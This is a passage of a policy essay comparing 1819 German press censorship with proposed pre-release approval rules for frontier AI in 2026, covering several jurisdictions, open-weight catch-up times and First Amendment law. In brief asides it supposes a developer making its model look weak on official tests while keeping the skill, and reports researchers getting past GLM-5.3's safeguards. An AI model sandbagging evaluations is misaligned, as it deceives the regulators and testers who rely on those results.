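Unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs in January, when the Democrats take control. A Democratic majority will probably give the bills more hearings, but the president may not sign them. The White House official's statement in July that the companies alone decide on releases gives little reason to think he wants a licensing law.

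### Disclosure without approval in Europe and California

The European Union requires developers to meet certain obligations, some of them before release, but does not make them wait for approval. Its AI Act of 2024 covers "general-purpose" models, and the obligations for their developers took effect in August 2025. Every developer must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material.

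Heavier duties apply to a model with "systemic risk". The act presumes this risk when training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, which can be well before training ends. It must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Under a code of practice that the Commission endorsed in 2025, signatories commit to sending a safety report at about the time of release.

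The developer does not have to wait for an answer to any of these. From August 2026 the Commission can fine a developer or order it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which is again a form of post-censorship. The act covers both open-weight models and hosted ones. It exempts developers of openly licensed models from some of the paperwork, unless the model carries systemic risk. A recall would do little about weights that people had already downloaded.

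California's law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026, is narrower and focuses more on informing the public. It applies to developers that train a model using more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above 500 million dollars. These developers must publish a safety framework and, by the time they release each new frontier model, a report on its risks and how they assessed them. The state does not review the report before publication, and companies may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details. The law therefore requires companies to publish technical reports, whereas the 1819 press law restricted the publication of pamphlets.

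### Registration in China

China comes closest to approval in advance. Seven agencies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued interim rules for generative AI that took effect in August 2023. A company that offers a service to the public in mainland China must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm if the service can influence public opinion or mobilise people, as almost any general chatbot can. On paper the company files documents, but officials also test the model, and in practice the company waits for them to accept the filing before opening the service. A business that builds an application on somebody else's registered model goes through a simpler local procedure.

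Officials set out the criteria for the assessment in a technical standard issued in February 2024. The standard listed 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values", such as incitement to subvert state power. The company needed a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and had to show that its model gave acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of a random sample. The model also had to refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions that it should not answer.

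Of all the current rules, the Chinese standard most resembles the 1819 system in what it protects. It is largely about what a model might tell a reader, whereas American officials in June worried about what a user might do with Fable 5. Unlike Prussian practice, it has written criteria that developers can test their own models against. A censor could review a text once, but a chatbot writes a new text for each user, so the authorities can only sample its behaviour and accept some failures.

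The rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, not to models themselves, so they exempt research and internal use. A Chinese laboratory therefore does not need to register under them to publish weights for foreigners to download, although it would have to register to run a public chatbot in mainland China on the same weights. The rules do not require approval for technical reports either.

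### Voluntary testing in the United Kingdom

In 2023 the British government set up a testing body, now called the AI Security Institute, that examines frontier models before release if their developers agree. It cannot compel a company to hand over a model or delay its release. Anthropic said on 12 June that the institute was among the bodies that had tested Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

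The American directive of that day covered all foreign nationals, so on its face it also cut off the British testers. A country that relies on voluntary access to models made abroad can lose that access through another government's decision, whatever the developer prefers. The British arrangement still has an advantage over the American one of 2026. The institute has no power to stop a release, so a company does not risk a ban by showing it a model early.

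### What triggers each rule

| Rule | Position in December 2026 | What it requires before release | What it reaches | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order and framework | In operation, voluntary | Government access for up to 30 days before trusted partners | Models, however released | Classified test of cyber ability |
| US accord | Signed, voluntary | No step for individual models | The six companies' internal controls | Signature |
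| MONITOR Act | Bill | Approval | Release of a model, presumably including weights | Advanced models |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Outside evaluation | Models and the reports on them | New frontier models |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government tests and federal standards | Released models and those in internal use | Frontier models |
| California | In force | Publication of a report | Models and reports | More than 10^26 operations; main duties above $500 million revenue |
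| EU | In force | Notice to the Commission, but no consent | Weights and hosted access; documentation for regulators | More than 10^25 operations, or designation |
| China | In force | Security assessment and accepted registration | Hosted services for the public | Power to influence opinion or mobilise people |
| UK | In operation, voluntary | None | Models that developers choose to share | Agreement |

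The thresholds in Europe and California work much like the twenty-sheet rule. A printer could tell whether the rule applied to him by counting his sheets before setting type, and a developer can tell by estimating its training operations before buying computing time. But neither number measures danger. A long book could be seditious, and a model trained cheaply and well can be more capable than a larger one from two years earlier.

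The test in the American order is meant to measure danger directly. In principle this makes it a better test, at least for hacking, because it could cover a small but skilled model and exclude a large, clumsy one. But a developer cannot apply the test itself and has to ask the NSA. An earlier order, issued by President Biden in 2023 and revoked by Trump in January 2025, had a public threshold. It required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a company could calculate for itself whether the rule applied.

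## Would AI models and reports move as books did?

When a Berlin censor refused a manuscript, the same text could come out in Hamburg or Zurich. A refused AI model will rarely reappear in another country, because its developer keeps the weights on guarded servers and training another copy costs more than almost anyone can pay. A company in a country without the rule is more likely to release a different model that can do much the same work. If the rule was meant to keep a dangerous capability from the public, it will then have failed, even though this isn't strictly displacement because the blocked model itself has not reappeared.

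### Where Fable 5's users went

The best evidence is on hosted access, because Anthropic had to switch off Fable 5 from 12 June to 1 July 2026. Nobody could smuggle the model out, since no customer had a copy. Users could wait, go to a competitor or use another Anthropic model. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, quoted Anthropic's assurance that its other models would stay available.

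The day after the shutdown, the Beijing company Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, launched an open-weight model, GLM-5.2. Shen (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* that developers and businesses around the world were reconsidering their dependence on American technology.

Some of them did try the Chinese model. OpenRouter is a service that lets developers switch easily between hundreds of models. According to *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post based on OpenRouter's traffic, Anthropic's share fell from 20.7 per cent in the week of Fable 5's launch to 17.6 per cent in the last full week of June, while Zhipu's rose to 6.7 per cent. The post puts Zhipu's starting share at zero, but its own daily figures imply a figure nearer 2 per cent.

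These numbers overstate the effect of the shutdown. GLM-5.2 was new and cheap, and would have drawn users anyway. Anthropic's traffic peaked in a launch week, and was still higher at the end of June (5.6 trillion tokens, the chunks of text that models process) than in the week before Fable 5 came out (about 4.6 trillion).

Business spending hardly moved towards China. In Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, which uses payments the company handles for other firms, the share of American businesses paying Anthropic rose by 1.4 percentage points in June, to 42.4 per cent. Only 5.8 per cent of firms that spent on AI used platforms offering open-weight and Chinese models, and 93.2 per cent of those also paid Anthropic. Ramp counts a firm as a customer if it pays anything, so these figures would not show it if a firm moved half its work elsewhere.

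Judging by the amount spent, OpenAI appears to have benefited most. In Slash's *Where Businesses Put Their AI Budgets in June 2026*, based on another payment company's card data, OpenAI gained significant share in the 30 days to 24 June, though more than half of those days were before the shutdown. Anthropic retook the lead in July, according to Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026*. The two companies together held about 98 per cent of the spending in both months. Although cheap models barely show up in spending data, that share leaves little room for a large move to Chinese suppliers.

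*Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users* attributes a June dip in Anthropic's revenue growth largely to the limits on Fable, and adds that growth has since rebounded. Anthropic still received more than 60 per cent of spending on the developer platform Vercel in every month from December 2025 to July 2026, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue*.

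Most customers therefore seem to have stayed with Anthropic or moved to its main American rival, while a minority of developers tried a Chinese model. This was a mild test, because Fable 5 had been on sale for three days and few businesses had come to rely on it. Even in the month after its return, it made up only 6 per cent of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. Withdrawing a model that companies had built into their products for a year would probably lead many more of them to switch.

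### Weights that get out

Weights can travel much as books did, because whoever has a copy can pass it on. In February 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook, offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week someone had put them on a file-sharing network, and Meta could not get them back by sending takedown requests. The French company Mistral shared a model with customers for early access, and in January 2024 an employee of one of those customers leaked it.

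Neither model was the strongest of its day, and both developers had already given copies to outsiders. A developer that offers only hosted access does not take the risk of giving out copies, so it is safer for an authority to allow limited hosted access than to let a developer share weights with a list of approved institutions.

An authority that approved open weights and later changed its mind could order the developer and the large download sites to remove the files, but anyone who kept a copy could upload it again under another name. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out that developers also can't enforce safeguards once people have downloaded the weights.

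Copying a model is almost free, but running it isn't. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reported that Moonshot AI, another Beijing developer, unveiled its Kimi K3 model on 17 July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscribers three days later because demand had overwhelmed its computers. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, far too many for a home computer. Most people who want such a model will use it through a company that runs it for them. Like the booksellers of 1819, these hosting companies have premises, accounts and something to lose, so a government can find and fine them.

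That would restrain ordinary users for a while, but it would do little to stop a criminal group or foreign state with its own servers. The obstacle also shrinks with time. *Open-weight models*, from the research group Epoch AI, lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year or less.

### Building under the threshold

Nvidia's H800 chip is a close modern counterpart to Herwegh's 21-sheet book. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of AI chips above certain thresholds, including one for how fast chips exchange data. Nvidia designed the H800 for Chinese customers, slowing its data exchange to stay under the limit. American officials rewrote the rule a year later to cover the H800. By then Chinese developers had bought H800s, and DeepSeek used about 2,000 of them to train the model underlying DeepSeek-R1,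 its reasoning model of January 2025.

Outside estimates also put that training run well below the 10^25 operations at which European law presumes systemic risk. DeepSeek probably kept the run small because it was short of chips, and the European threshold may have played no part. The result still matters to anyone setting such a threshold, because R1 was only about four months behind the best closed models when DeepSeek released its weights.

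A threshold based on what a model can do is harder to design around. Before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits (programs that attack a software flaw) and deliberately reduced it. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, found Moonshot's account of this unusually frank for a launch announcement. No law is known to have required the change. If a rule had required it, Moonshot would have done what the rule-maker wanted, whereas Herwegh avoided the censor without softening his authors' opinions.

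Anyone who has the weights can still train the model further and may recover some of the missing skill. A developer could also make its model look weak on the official test while leaving the skill in place, though this is harder with the American benchmarks because they are classified.

### Developers in other countries

Printing was cheap enough for Schläpfer to found his Swiss press at 22. An American developer refused approval would need a new supply of advanced chips, enough electricity, and engineers willing to emigrate in order to move abroad, and the US government could use export controls to stop it taking its model weights. Only a few companies train frontier models, and their identities are well known. The authorities therefore have an advantage at the source that Prussia never had.

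But those companies are in more than one country. Zhipu and Moonshot do not need American consent to publish weights, and China's registration rules do not stop them. Their motives are partly commercial. Krywko explains that giving K3 away could spread it far beyond Moonshot's computers and help it compete with American companies that keep their weights private.

That could change, just as the Swiss refuge became less dependable after 1843. In August 2026 Zhipu temporarily withheld the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, on safety grounds. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly giving that reason. Companies that delay or trim their own releases might accept a formal rule, or at least not oppose one.

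The US government could also forbid American companies to host foreign models, much as the Ten Articles of 1832 controlled the circulation of papers printed abroad. This would keep the models out of most American offices but would not stop attackers from using them. An agreement with China would do more, because it would bring the leading sources of open weights in both countries under control. The German states had the same problem with publications from neighbouring states, and solved much of it by making each government answerable to the others.

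### How far behind are the open models?

The value of refusing to approve a model depends on how soon a model not subject to the rule matches it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each major open-weight release with the first publicly available closed model to reach its score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, against 368 for the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2. A closed model had first reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

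Others have found longer gaps, especially in hacking. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch, October 2026) based its estimate on a comparison of GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models. AISI, the British government's testing institute, reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the cyber gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025. CAISI, the American testing body, judged GLM-5.2 about equal to a closed model of December 2025 overall, and to one of February 2026 in cyber skills.

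| Who measured | What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open-weight model, general ability | 93 days |
| Raschka | Best American open-weight model, general ability | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | Average since January 2026, general ability | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026), general ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
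| Barry | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates differ partly because they use different tests. *How far behind are open models?*, which uses 17 benchmarks, puts open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private questions. Developers can train on public questions, on purpose or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide. Raschka's estimate of three months would then be at the low end of a realistic range.

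### What a refusal buys

Suppose a developer is ready to release the world's strongest model on 1 March, and a foreign open-weight model will match it 93 days later, on 2 June. If officials review the model for 30 days and then approve it, the public gets it on 31 March. No rival will have matched it by then, so the review delays public access to the capability by the full 30 days.

If officials refuse permission permanently, the public gets the same capability from the foreign model on 2 June. The ban has kept it away for 93 days, which is 63 more than the review did. A five-year ban would have had the same effect. The time bought is the length of the hold or the time until an uncontrolled model catches up, whichever is shorter:

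*time bought = min(length of the hold, time until an uncontrolled match)*

With a gap of six to seven months, as in cybersecurity, a permanent refusal would gain about 180 to 210 days. A short review would have its full effect in either case.

Raschka's 93 days is a convenient figure for this calculation, but it includes time after rivals had caught up. It is the age, on 3 December, of the closed model that the best open one matched, and it grows daily until somebody releases a better open model. Rivals took only 64 days to match that closed model, because Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. The wait was longer for other prominent releases: 95 days for Kimi K3, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Ergo. Three months is a fair round number for general ability, but any particular refusal might gain two months or six.

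The gap would also change if governments began refusing models. Refusals might lengthen it, because smaller developers often catch up by training on a stronger model's answers, which they could not do if nobody outside the company had access to the model. But refusals would also give foreign developers more customers and revenue, and they could spend the money on catching up. The 2026 figures do not show which effect would be larger.

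Repeated refusals also would not steadily widen the gap between American companies' models and those the public could use. If the United States refused every frontier model, Americans would always have roughly the capabilities of the best foreign open-weight model, some months behind what American companies had built. American developers would lose the sales that pay for their research.

### What defenders can do with the time

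A few months' delay can matter a great deal in cybersecurity, because defenders can use the time to find and repair flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos model to selected partners. About five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that comparable models had arrived. GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, and anyone could download it. In the meantime, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

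Fasano and colleagues wrote for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu and has an interest in showing that its caution was worthwhile. But they also cite CAISI's separate finding that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The case fits the worked example well, because a restriction with no end date gained about five months.

Uren (2026) argued in June that progress in open-weight models had already made the debate over Mythos moot. Uren is right that the capability was going to spread whatever Anthropic did, but the months before it spread may still have been useful.

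Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3 on the period between the publication of a fix and its delivery to users. The model used fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to produce working attacks on six recent Firefox releases, for about $1,000 per attack. A hold therefore protects people only once the repaired software is on their machines. An authority checking whether a delay was working would have to count installed fixes, because a count of discovered flaws would overstate the delay's success.

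By October little time was left. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a run of critical disclosures that people were calling "Black October" and reports that security teams were under strain. Lambert also thought more people were now working to repair the internet's software, and he took the strain as a sign that the system was working. Nobody can show how much worse the autumn would have been if Mythos had gone on general sale in April, or how much better if its release had been even slower.

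The foreign substitute can also be less safe than the model it replaces. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts, and none of those techniques worked on the safeguarded Claude models they tested. A reader who bought a banned poem from Zurich got the same poem, but a user who turns from a refused American model to an open Chinese one may get similar skill with much weaker controls. Refusing the American model gives more people a reason to use the Chinese one.

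Delaying a model's release is less useful when nobody can issue a fix. If a model made it easier to produce a biological weapon, three months would be enough to warn laboratories and perhaps tighten the screening of orders for genetic material, but not to develop and distribute a vaccine. A refusal that is justified by one danger may therefore achieve little against another.

### Partners and the developer's own staff

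Access for selected partners resembles the Austrian grade that let approved scholars read a forbidden book. The 10,000 vulnerabilities suggest that this compromise can do some good, but it also affects who benefits. Partners in Project Glasswing could protect their own systems with a tool that their smaller competitors could not buy. OpenAI limited its preview of GPT-5.6 in the same way, at the government's request.

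Foreign developers also release models in stages, without any official list. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot offered the model on its own servers in late October and promised the weights by 4 November. Until it released the weights, Moonshot could still have withdrawn the model if users had found something alarming. Under an approval rule, regulators could require a longer hosted period before every open-weight release, and refuse the release only if hosted use went badly.

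A company could also keep using a model internally after being refused approval to release it. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, has pointed out that rules on release do not cover this use. Unlike an unpublished manuscript, which affects nobody, a frontier model can write software and help design its successor without public access. Any risk that the model itself might misbehave would remain. The developer might even gain an advantage, because its customers and smaller rivals would not have the model.

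Outsiders cannot easily tell how large that private lead is. Raschka notes that his dates come from public releases and that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The June directive reached slightly further into the company than a release rule would, since it barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the two models, but it did not restrict American staff.

### Would approval make technical reports thinner?

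A technical report could move as easily as anything Heine wrote. Its author can email it abroad, and the PGP book showed how hard it is to keep a text inside a country. But unlike Heine, who wanted to reach readers, a company often prefers to tell its competitors less. When OpenAI published its report on GPT-4 in March 2023, it left out the model's size, hardware and training method, citing competition and safety, though no official had asked it to. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in a launch post instead of a technical report, as Maier points out, and nobody outside the company could check its results until the weights appeared.

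If officials objected to a company's report, the company would therefore have little reason to fight or to publish elsewhere. It would delete the disputed section and release the model. Of the four possible outcomes for a refused work, reports would mostly end in alteration or silence.

Methods would still spread through other people's writing. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, without explaining how it had trained it. DeepSeek published its own method with R1 in January 2025. Requiring approval for American reports would not have stopped DeepSeek from publishing. It might have protected a method that only one company knew, but only until that company's engineers changed jobs.

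The bigger loss would be what reports reveal about a model's behaviour. Officials worried about hacking might want to withhold test results that attackers could use to choose a model, though customers and defenders need the same results. Officials might also withhold results that embarrass them. After the June shutdown, Anthropic published tests in which much weaker models reproduced the exploit behind the government's directive. These tests were the main public evidence that officials had overreacted. If the report had needed approval, the officials it criticised could have stopped it, much as Prussia's interior minister could keep newspapers from printing judgments against his censors.

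A rule would also have to specify whose reports it covered. Fasano and colleagues wrote about a competitor's model, and Ament and colleagues work for an independent research group. They could test GLM-5.3 as they did because its weights were public. A rule limited to developers' reports on their own models would miss this work, but covering every report on a frontier model's capabilities would require independent testers to submit their reports to the censor too.

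None of the American bills, nor the European or Chinese rules, requires official approval for a technical report. California's law instead requires a risk report by the time of release, and the FRONTIER Act would do something similar nationally. If a new rule also made the report wait for approval, a developer with an approved model and an unapproved report would have to break California's law or hold back the model. Officials could then block a model by delaying approval of its report.

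A workable rule could avoid this by requiring the developer to file the full report with the authority when it applies to release the model, and to publish a public version on the day of release. The authority could ask for redactions in the categories California already allows, but could not delay the rest. The bird-flu dispute shows that security researchers and foreign governments would then ask for the redacted passages, and somebody would have to decide quickly which of many applicants could be trusted with them.

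## Is an approval rule lawful, and what would keep it from being abused?

American courts presume that a prior restraint on expression is unconstitutional. A developer that was denied approval could therefore bring a serious legal challenge, which no German author could do in 1819. But the government can overcome the presumption, and the Supreme Court has explained how film censors can do so. Whether these rules protect AI developers depends on whether a model counts as speech, and lawyers disagree about that.

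### What *Freedman v. Maryland* requires

In 1962 Ronald Freedman, who owned a cinema in Baltimore, refused to submit a film to Maryland's board of censors. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Freedman v. Maryland*, the film was an unobjectionable French one about the Irish revolution, and Freedman wanted to test the submission requirement. By then only four states and a few cities still censored films. His lawyers argued, among other things, that the law allowed indefinite delay. His case took two years to reach the Supreme Court.

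In 1965 the Court overturned his conviction without forbidding film censorship. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a state could make exhibitors submit films to a censor only if its procedure had three safeguards:

- The censor has to prove that the Constitution does not protect the film, which in this case meant proving that it was obscene.
- The censor must, within a short fixed period, either license the film or go to court. Any ban before a judge rules can only preserve the status quo, for the shortest time that sound judicial procedure allows.
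- The courts must reach a final decision promptly.

Maryland's procedure had none of these safeguards. The exhibitor had to start the case and persuade the judges, and the ban stayed in place however long that took. The U.S. Supreme Court pointed out that the state could have convicted Freedman for showing a film that no court had ever found obscene.

Justice William O. Douglas agreed with the result in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Freedman v. Maryland*, but wrote in his concurrence that he would end "all forms and types of censorship". The majority's narrower rule still allowed censorship that followed the required procedure, and Maryland kept its censorship board until 1981.

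Three years after *Freedman*, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the fixed period in a local Illinois ordinance was too long. The ordinance gave officials 50 to 57 days to finish their own process before anyone went to court. Judges would probably allow more time for AI, because testing a model takes weeks, while a censor can watch a film in an evening. But open-weight models have recently matched leading closed ones in about two to six months, so a government that could hold a model for 57 days without going to court could already achieve much of what a refusal would.

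Prussia's censorship court of 1843 was the best protection any author had under the German rule, but it would have failed the *Freedman* test because the author had to bring the case and the text could not be printed while the judges considered it.

The test also depends on a judge having a legal standard to apply. Film censors had to show that a film was obscene, and American courts had tried to define obscenity. Courts have no equivalent definition of a model too dangerous to release, so Congress would have to write one.

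### Are a model's weights speech?

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that the First Amendment's protection of speech probably covers the algorithms used to train and run a model but not its weights. Engineers write algorithms as readable text, discuss them and teach them in universities, but nobody discusses trillions of weights one by one. Mark and Scher think weights are closer to object code, the version of a program that only a machine reads. They say an appeals court refused to protect object code in the dispute over Daniel Bernstein's encryption program, but Judge Fletcher's opinion expressly left that question undecided, and the full court later withdrew the opinion.

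Michel Paradis, a lawyer who also teaches at Columbia, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024). He treats algorithms as instructions. American courts have given governments more freedom to restrict instructions, such as those for evading tax or making drugs. But he sees a model's weights as data that encode a large body of human writing selected by people. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained only on MSNBC's. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that presenting a curated compilation of other people's speech is expressive activity. Paradis concludes that rules on the size, development or distribution of language models should face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a rule is narrowly tailored to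 a compelling interest.

Three law professors, Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Alan Rozenshtein, argue that weights are not expression because no human writes them and no human can read them. Paradis replies that nobody can read the etched surface of a CD either, and that the First Amendment protects music although it has no literal meaning.

This answers the point about reading better than the point about writing. Unlike a CD, which plays back what somebody recorded, a model can produce a working cyberattack that nobody wrote. Developers also train models by scoring their attempts at tasks, which involves much less of the editorial selection that Paradis's argument relies on. The argument is therefore strongest against rules on the opinions a model expresses, such as China's, and weakest against a test of hacking skill.

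Even if the First Amendment covers models, Mark and Scher expect an approval rule to survive as an "administrative prior restraint", the category for licensing schemes. Such a scheme needs clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and the government must justify each refusal. These requirements are essentially the *Freedman* safeguards with written standards added.

A scheme might not need them if a court considered it content-neutral, meaning that it applied regardless of what anyone expressed. It would then only have to be substantially related to an important government interest. Mark and Scher expect courts to accept preventing AI disasters as such an interest, since judges have repeatedly upheld rules on software because of what the software does. But they concede that some safety tests involve evaluating text, such as instructions for making a biological weapon, and that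 a court may apply strict scrutiny to those tests.

For that situation, Mark and Scher rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). Activists wanted to teach law and conflict resolution to two groups that the United States had designated as terrorist. The Supreme Court upheld the ban on this help without requiring proof that either group was about to attack. Mark and Scher take this to mean that a speculative future harm can justify a restriction. The comparison is loose because the ban covered help given directly to named groups, which the Court distinguished from independent advocacy, whereas a developer who publishes weights gives them to everybody.

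Technical reports have much stronger protection. Mark and Scher also concluded that stopping publication under a scheme for classifying AI research would be a classic prior restraint. The government would have to show that publishing would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. That standard comes from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court let newspapers print a secret history of the Vietnam War. Judge Warren restrained the hydrogen-bomb article in 1979, but his ruling does not bind other courts, and he had evidence of what such bombs can do. Mark and Scher found no clear precedent for restraining publication because of a speculative danger. A rule requiring approval for every technical report would therefore very probably fail, even if a rule for models survived.

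They also argue that Congress has to create the power to approve models, because courts do not let agencies find sweeping new powers in old statutes. This makes the administration's use of export controls against Anthropic in June 2026 legally doubtful, but a company in that position has little incentive to sue. A developer that holds back a model at officials' request, as OpenAI did, has no order to challenge. The Dutch bird-flu researchers also lost their chance to challenge the licence rule, because they complied with it. A statute would at least give developers a formal decision to challenge in court.

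### Who wants approval, and who objects

In September 2026 Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, called for a law requiring independent monitors inside AI companies but did not mention approval before release. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) wrote that "unenforceable voluntary commitments and self-regulation will not cut it". He also warned against rules that would lock in monopolies, bypass important state laws or give companies broad exemptions. On 3 December his office announced the MONITOR Act, which would require approval, in a release carried by Targeted News Service.

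A coalition of advocacy groups, including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to Senate leaders three days after Schiff's September article. In the letter, posted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the groups asked for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent evaluation, and more examination of models before companies deploy them internally or publicly. They did not ask for licences by name, but a binding standard that a model must meet before deployment would work much like a licence.

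In June, OpenAI and Anthropic proposed different government powers over frontier models. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examined OpenAI's plan for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. CAISI would have to evaluate each frontier model before release but could not block its release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. Anthropic's plan, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse deployments that failed its tests.

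In October, however, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than under existing law.

The Center for American Progress, a think tank, wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model. Any restriction would come with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override, whatever legal authority officials used. The Center accepts that the action against Anthropic's models in June may have been legitimate, but it worries that officials could abuse a secret power. In its hypothetical examples, they give one political party early access to a new model before an election and refuse it to the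 other, or delay one company's release to help a competitor in which the president's family has invested.

In May, before any of this, Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation opposed approval altogether. He argued that once companies need permission, technical decisions inevitably become political, and developers compete more on their standing with regulators than on the quality of their models. Even the narrow requirement that former national security officials submit their books for review has produced years of disputes. He would instead give CAISI more money, keep testing collaborative and fix the insecure software that makes hacking easy.

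The German record supports Castro's prediction about politics. Halle won an exemption partly because it had been politically quiet, and a single royal order slowed Prussian sales of everything Brockhaus published. But the events of June 2026 count against his remedy, because politics affected release decisions even though no statute required approval.

His warning about delay is less convincing. He notes that the Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft, but GPT-5.6 went from restricted preview to general release in 13 days. That was one model, and it had the attention of senior officials, so a queue of applications would take longer, though hardly years.

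### Repairing the German design

Many of the rule's failings came from the way governments designed and staffed it.

| Feature | German record, 1819–1848 | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Written criteria | Prussia approved none for general use until 1843 | Publish the criteria and keep only the test questions secret |
| Reviewers | In Prussia, officials and professors in their spare time, without salaries | Paid full-time experts whom the developer does not choose |
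| Deadline | None in the federal law | A fixed number of days, after which the government must go to court |
| Reasons | Prussian censors at first did not have to give written reasons, and later could not always give the real ones | Full written reasons for the developer and the judge, with a public summary |
| Appeal | To other officials, then from 1843 to a Prussian court | An independent court, with the burden of proof on the government |
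| Subject | Every periodical and short work | A closed list of dangers that only the legislature can extend |
| Expiry | Five years, then no end date | The law lapses unless the legislature passes it again |
| Liability | No prosecution for approved works, but editors could lose the right to edit | No penalty for an approved release, but no protection from claims for harm |
| Other states | Each government had to answer to the others | Shared test results, with no duty to suppress a model at another state's request |

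Most of these repairs are harder to make than they look.

### Criteria and reviewers

Prussia's minister of culture doubted that anyone could write definite criteria for censors. Criteria for hacking skill are easier to write, since two testers can run the same tasks and compare results. But Khan points out that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or how far a model can improve itself, and OpenAI's plan uses the term "severe risk" throughout without defining it. A regulator that could refuse a model for such reasons would have almost as much freedom as a Prussian censor. Congress could limit the approval rule to dangers that testers can measure, and add others once there are ways to measure them.

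Clear criteria also take time to write, because binding rules normally require public notice, a period for comment and a reasoned explanation of each change. Khan thinks this process would protect the regulator from capture by the companies with the most technical knowledge. Mark and Scher worry that it is too slow for AI. Both are right, and a practical compromise would be to define the dangers and thresholds by formal rule while letting testers change individual test tasks as models improve.

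The bills in Congress differ mainly over whether private verifiers or government evaluators should test the models. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article on an earlier bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, defends private verifiers because the tests they would run do not exist yet. Khan replies that, with only about five frontier developers, the government could probably do the work faster and more independently.

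Khan has the better case. Prussian publishers paid their censors by the sheet but could not choose them, so a censor gained nothing by being lenient. If developers can choose their verifiers, lenient verifiers will attract more business, and with so few developers, each verifier would depend on one or two customers. The July version of the FRONTIER Act has the Commerce Department license and oversee the verifiers, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan. That would help, but assigning verifiers to developers would remove the incentive to be lenient.

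### What happens when the deadline passes

A deadline needs a rule for what happens when officials miss it. If silence counts as refusal, an understaffed office blocks models without deciding anything, much as Berlin's idle censorship board did in the 1830s. If silence counts as approval, as in OpenAI's plan, the check depends on CAISI having enough staff to review models in time. Under *Freedman*, the government must go to court or let the film be shown, which avoids both problems.

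The earlier Obernolte–Trahan bill came close to that approach. According to the Washington Examiner, if a verifier found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block its deployment. The government would have to bring the case and produce evidence.

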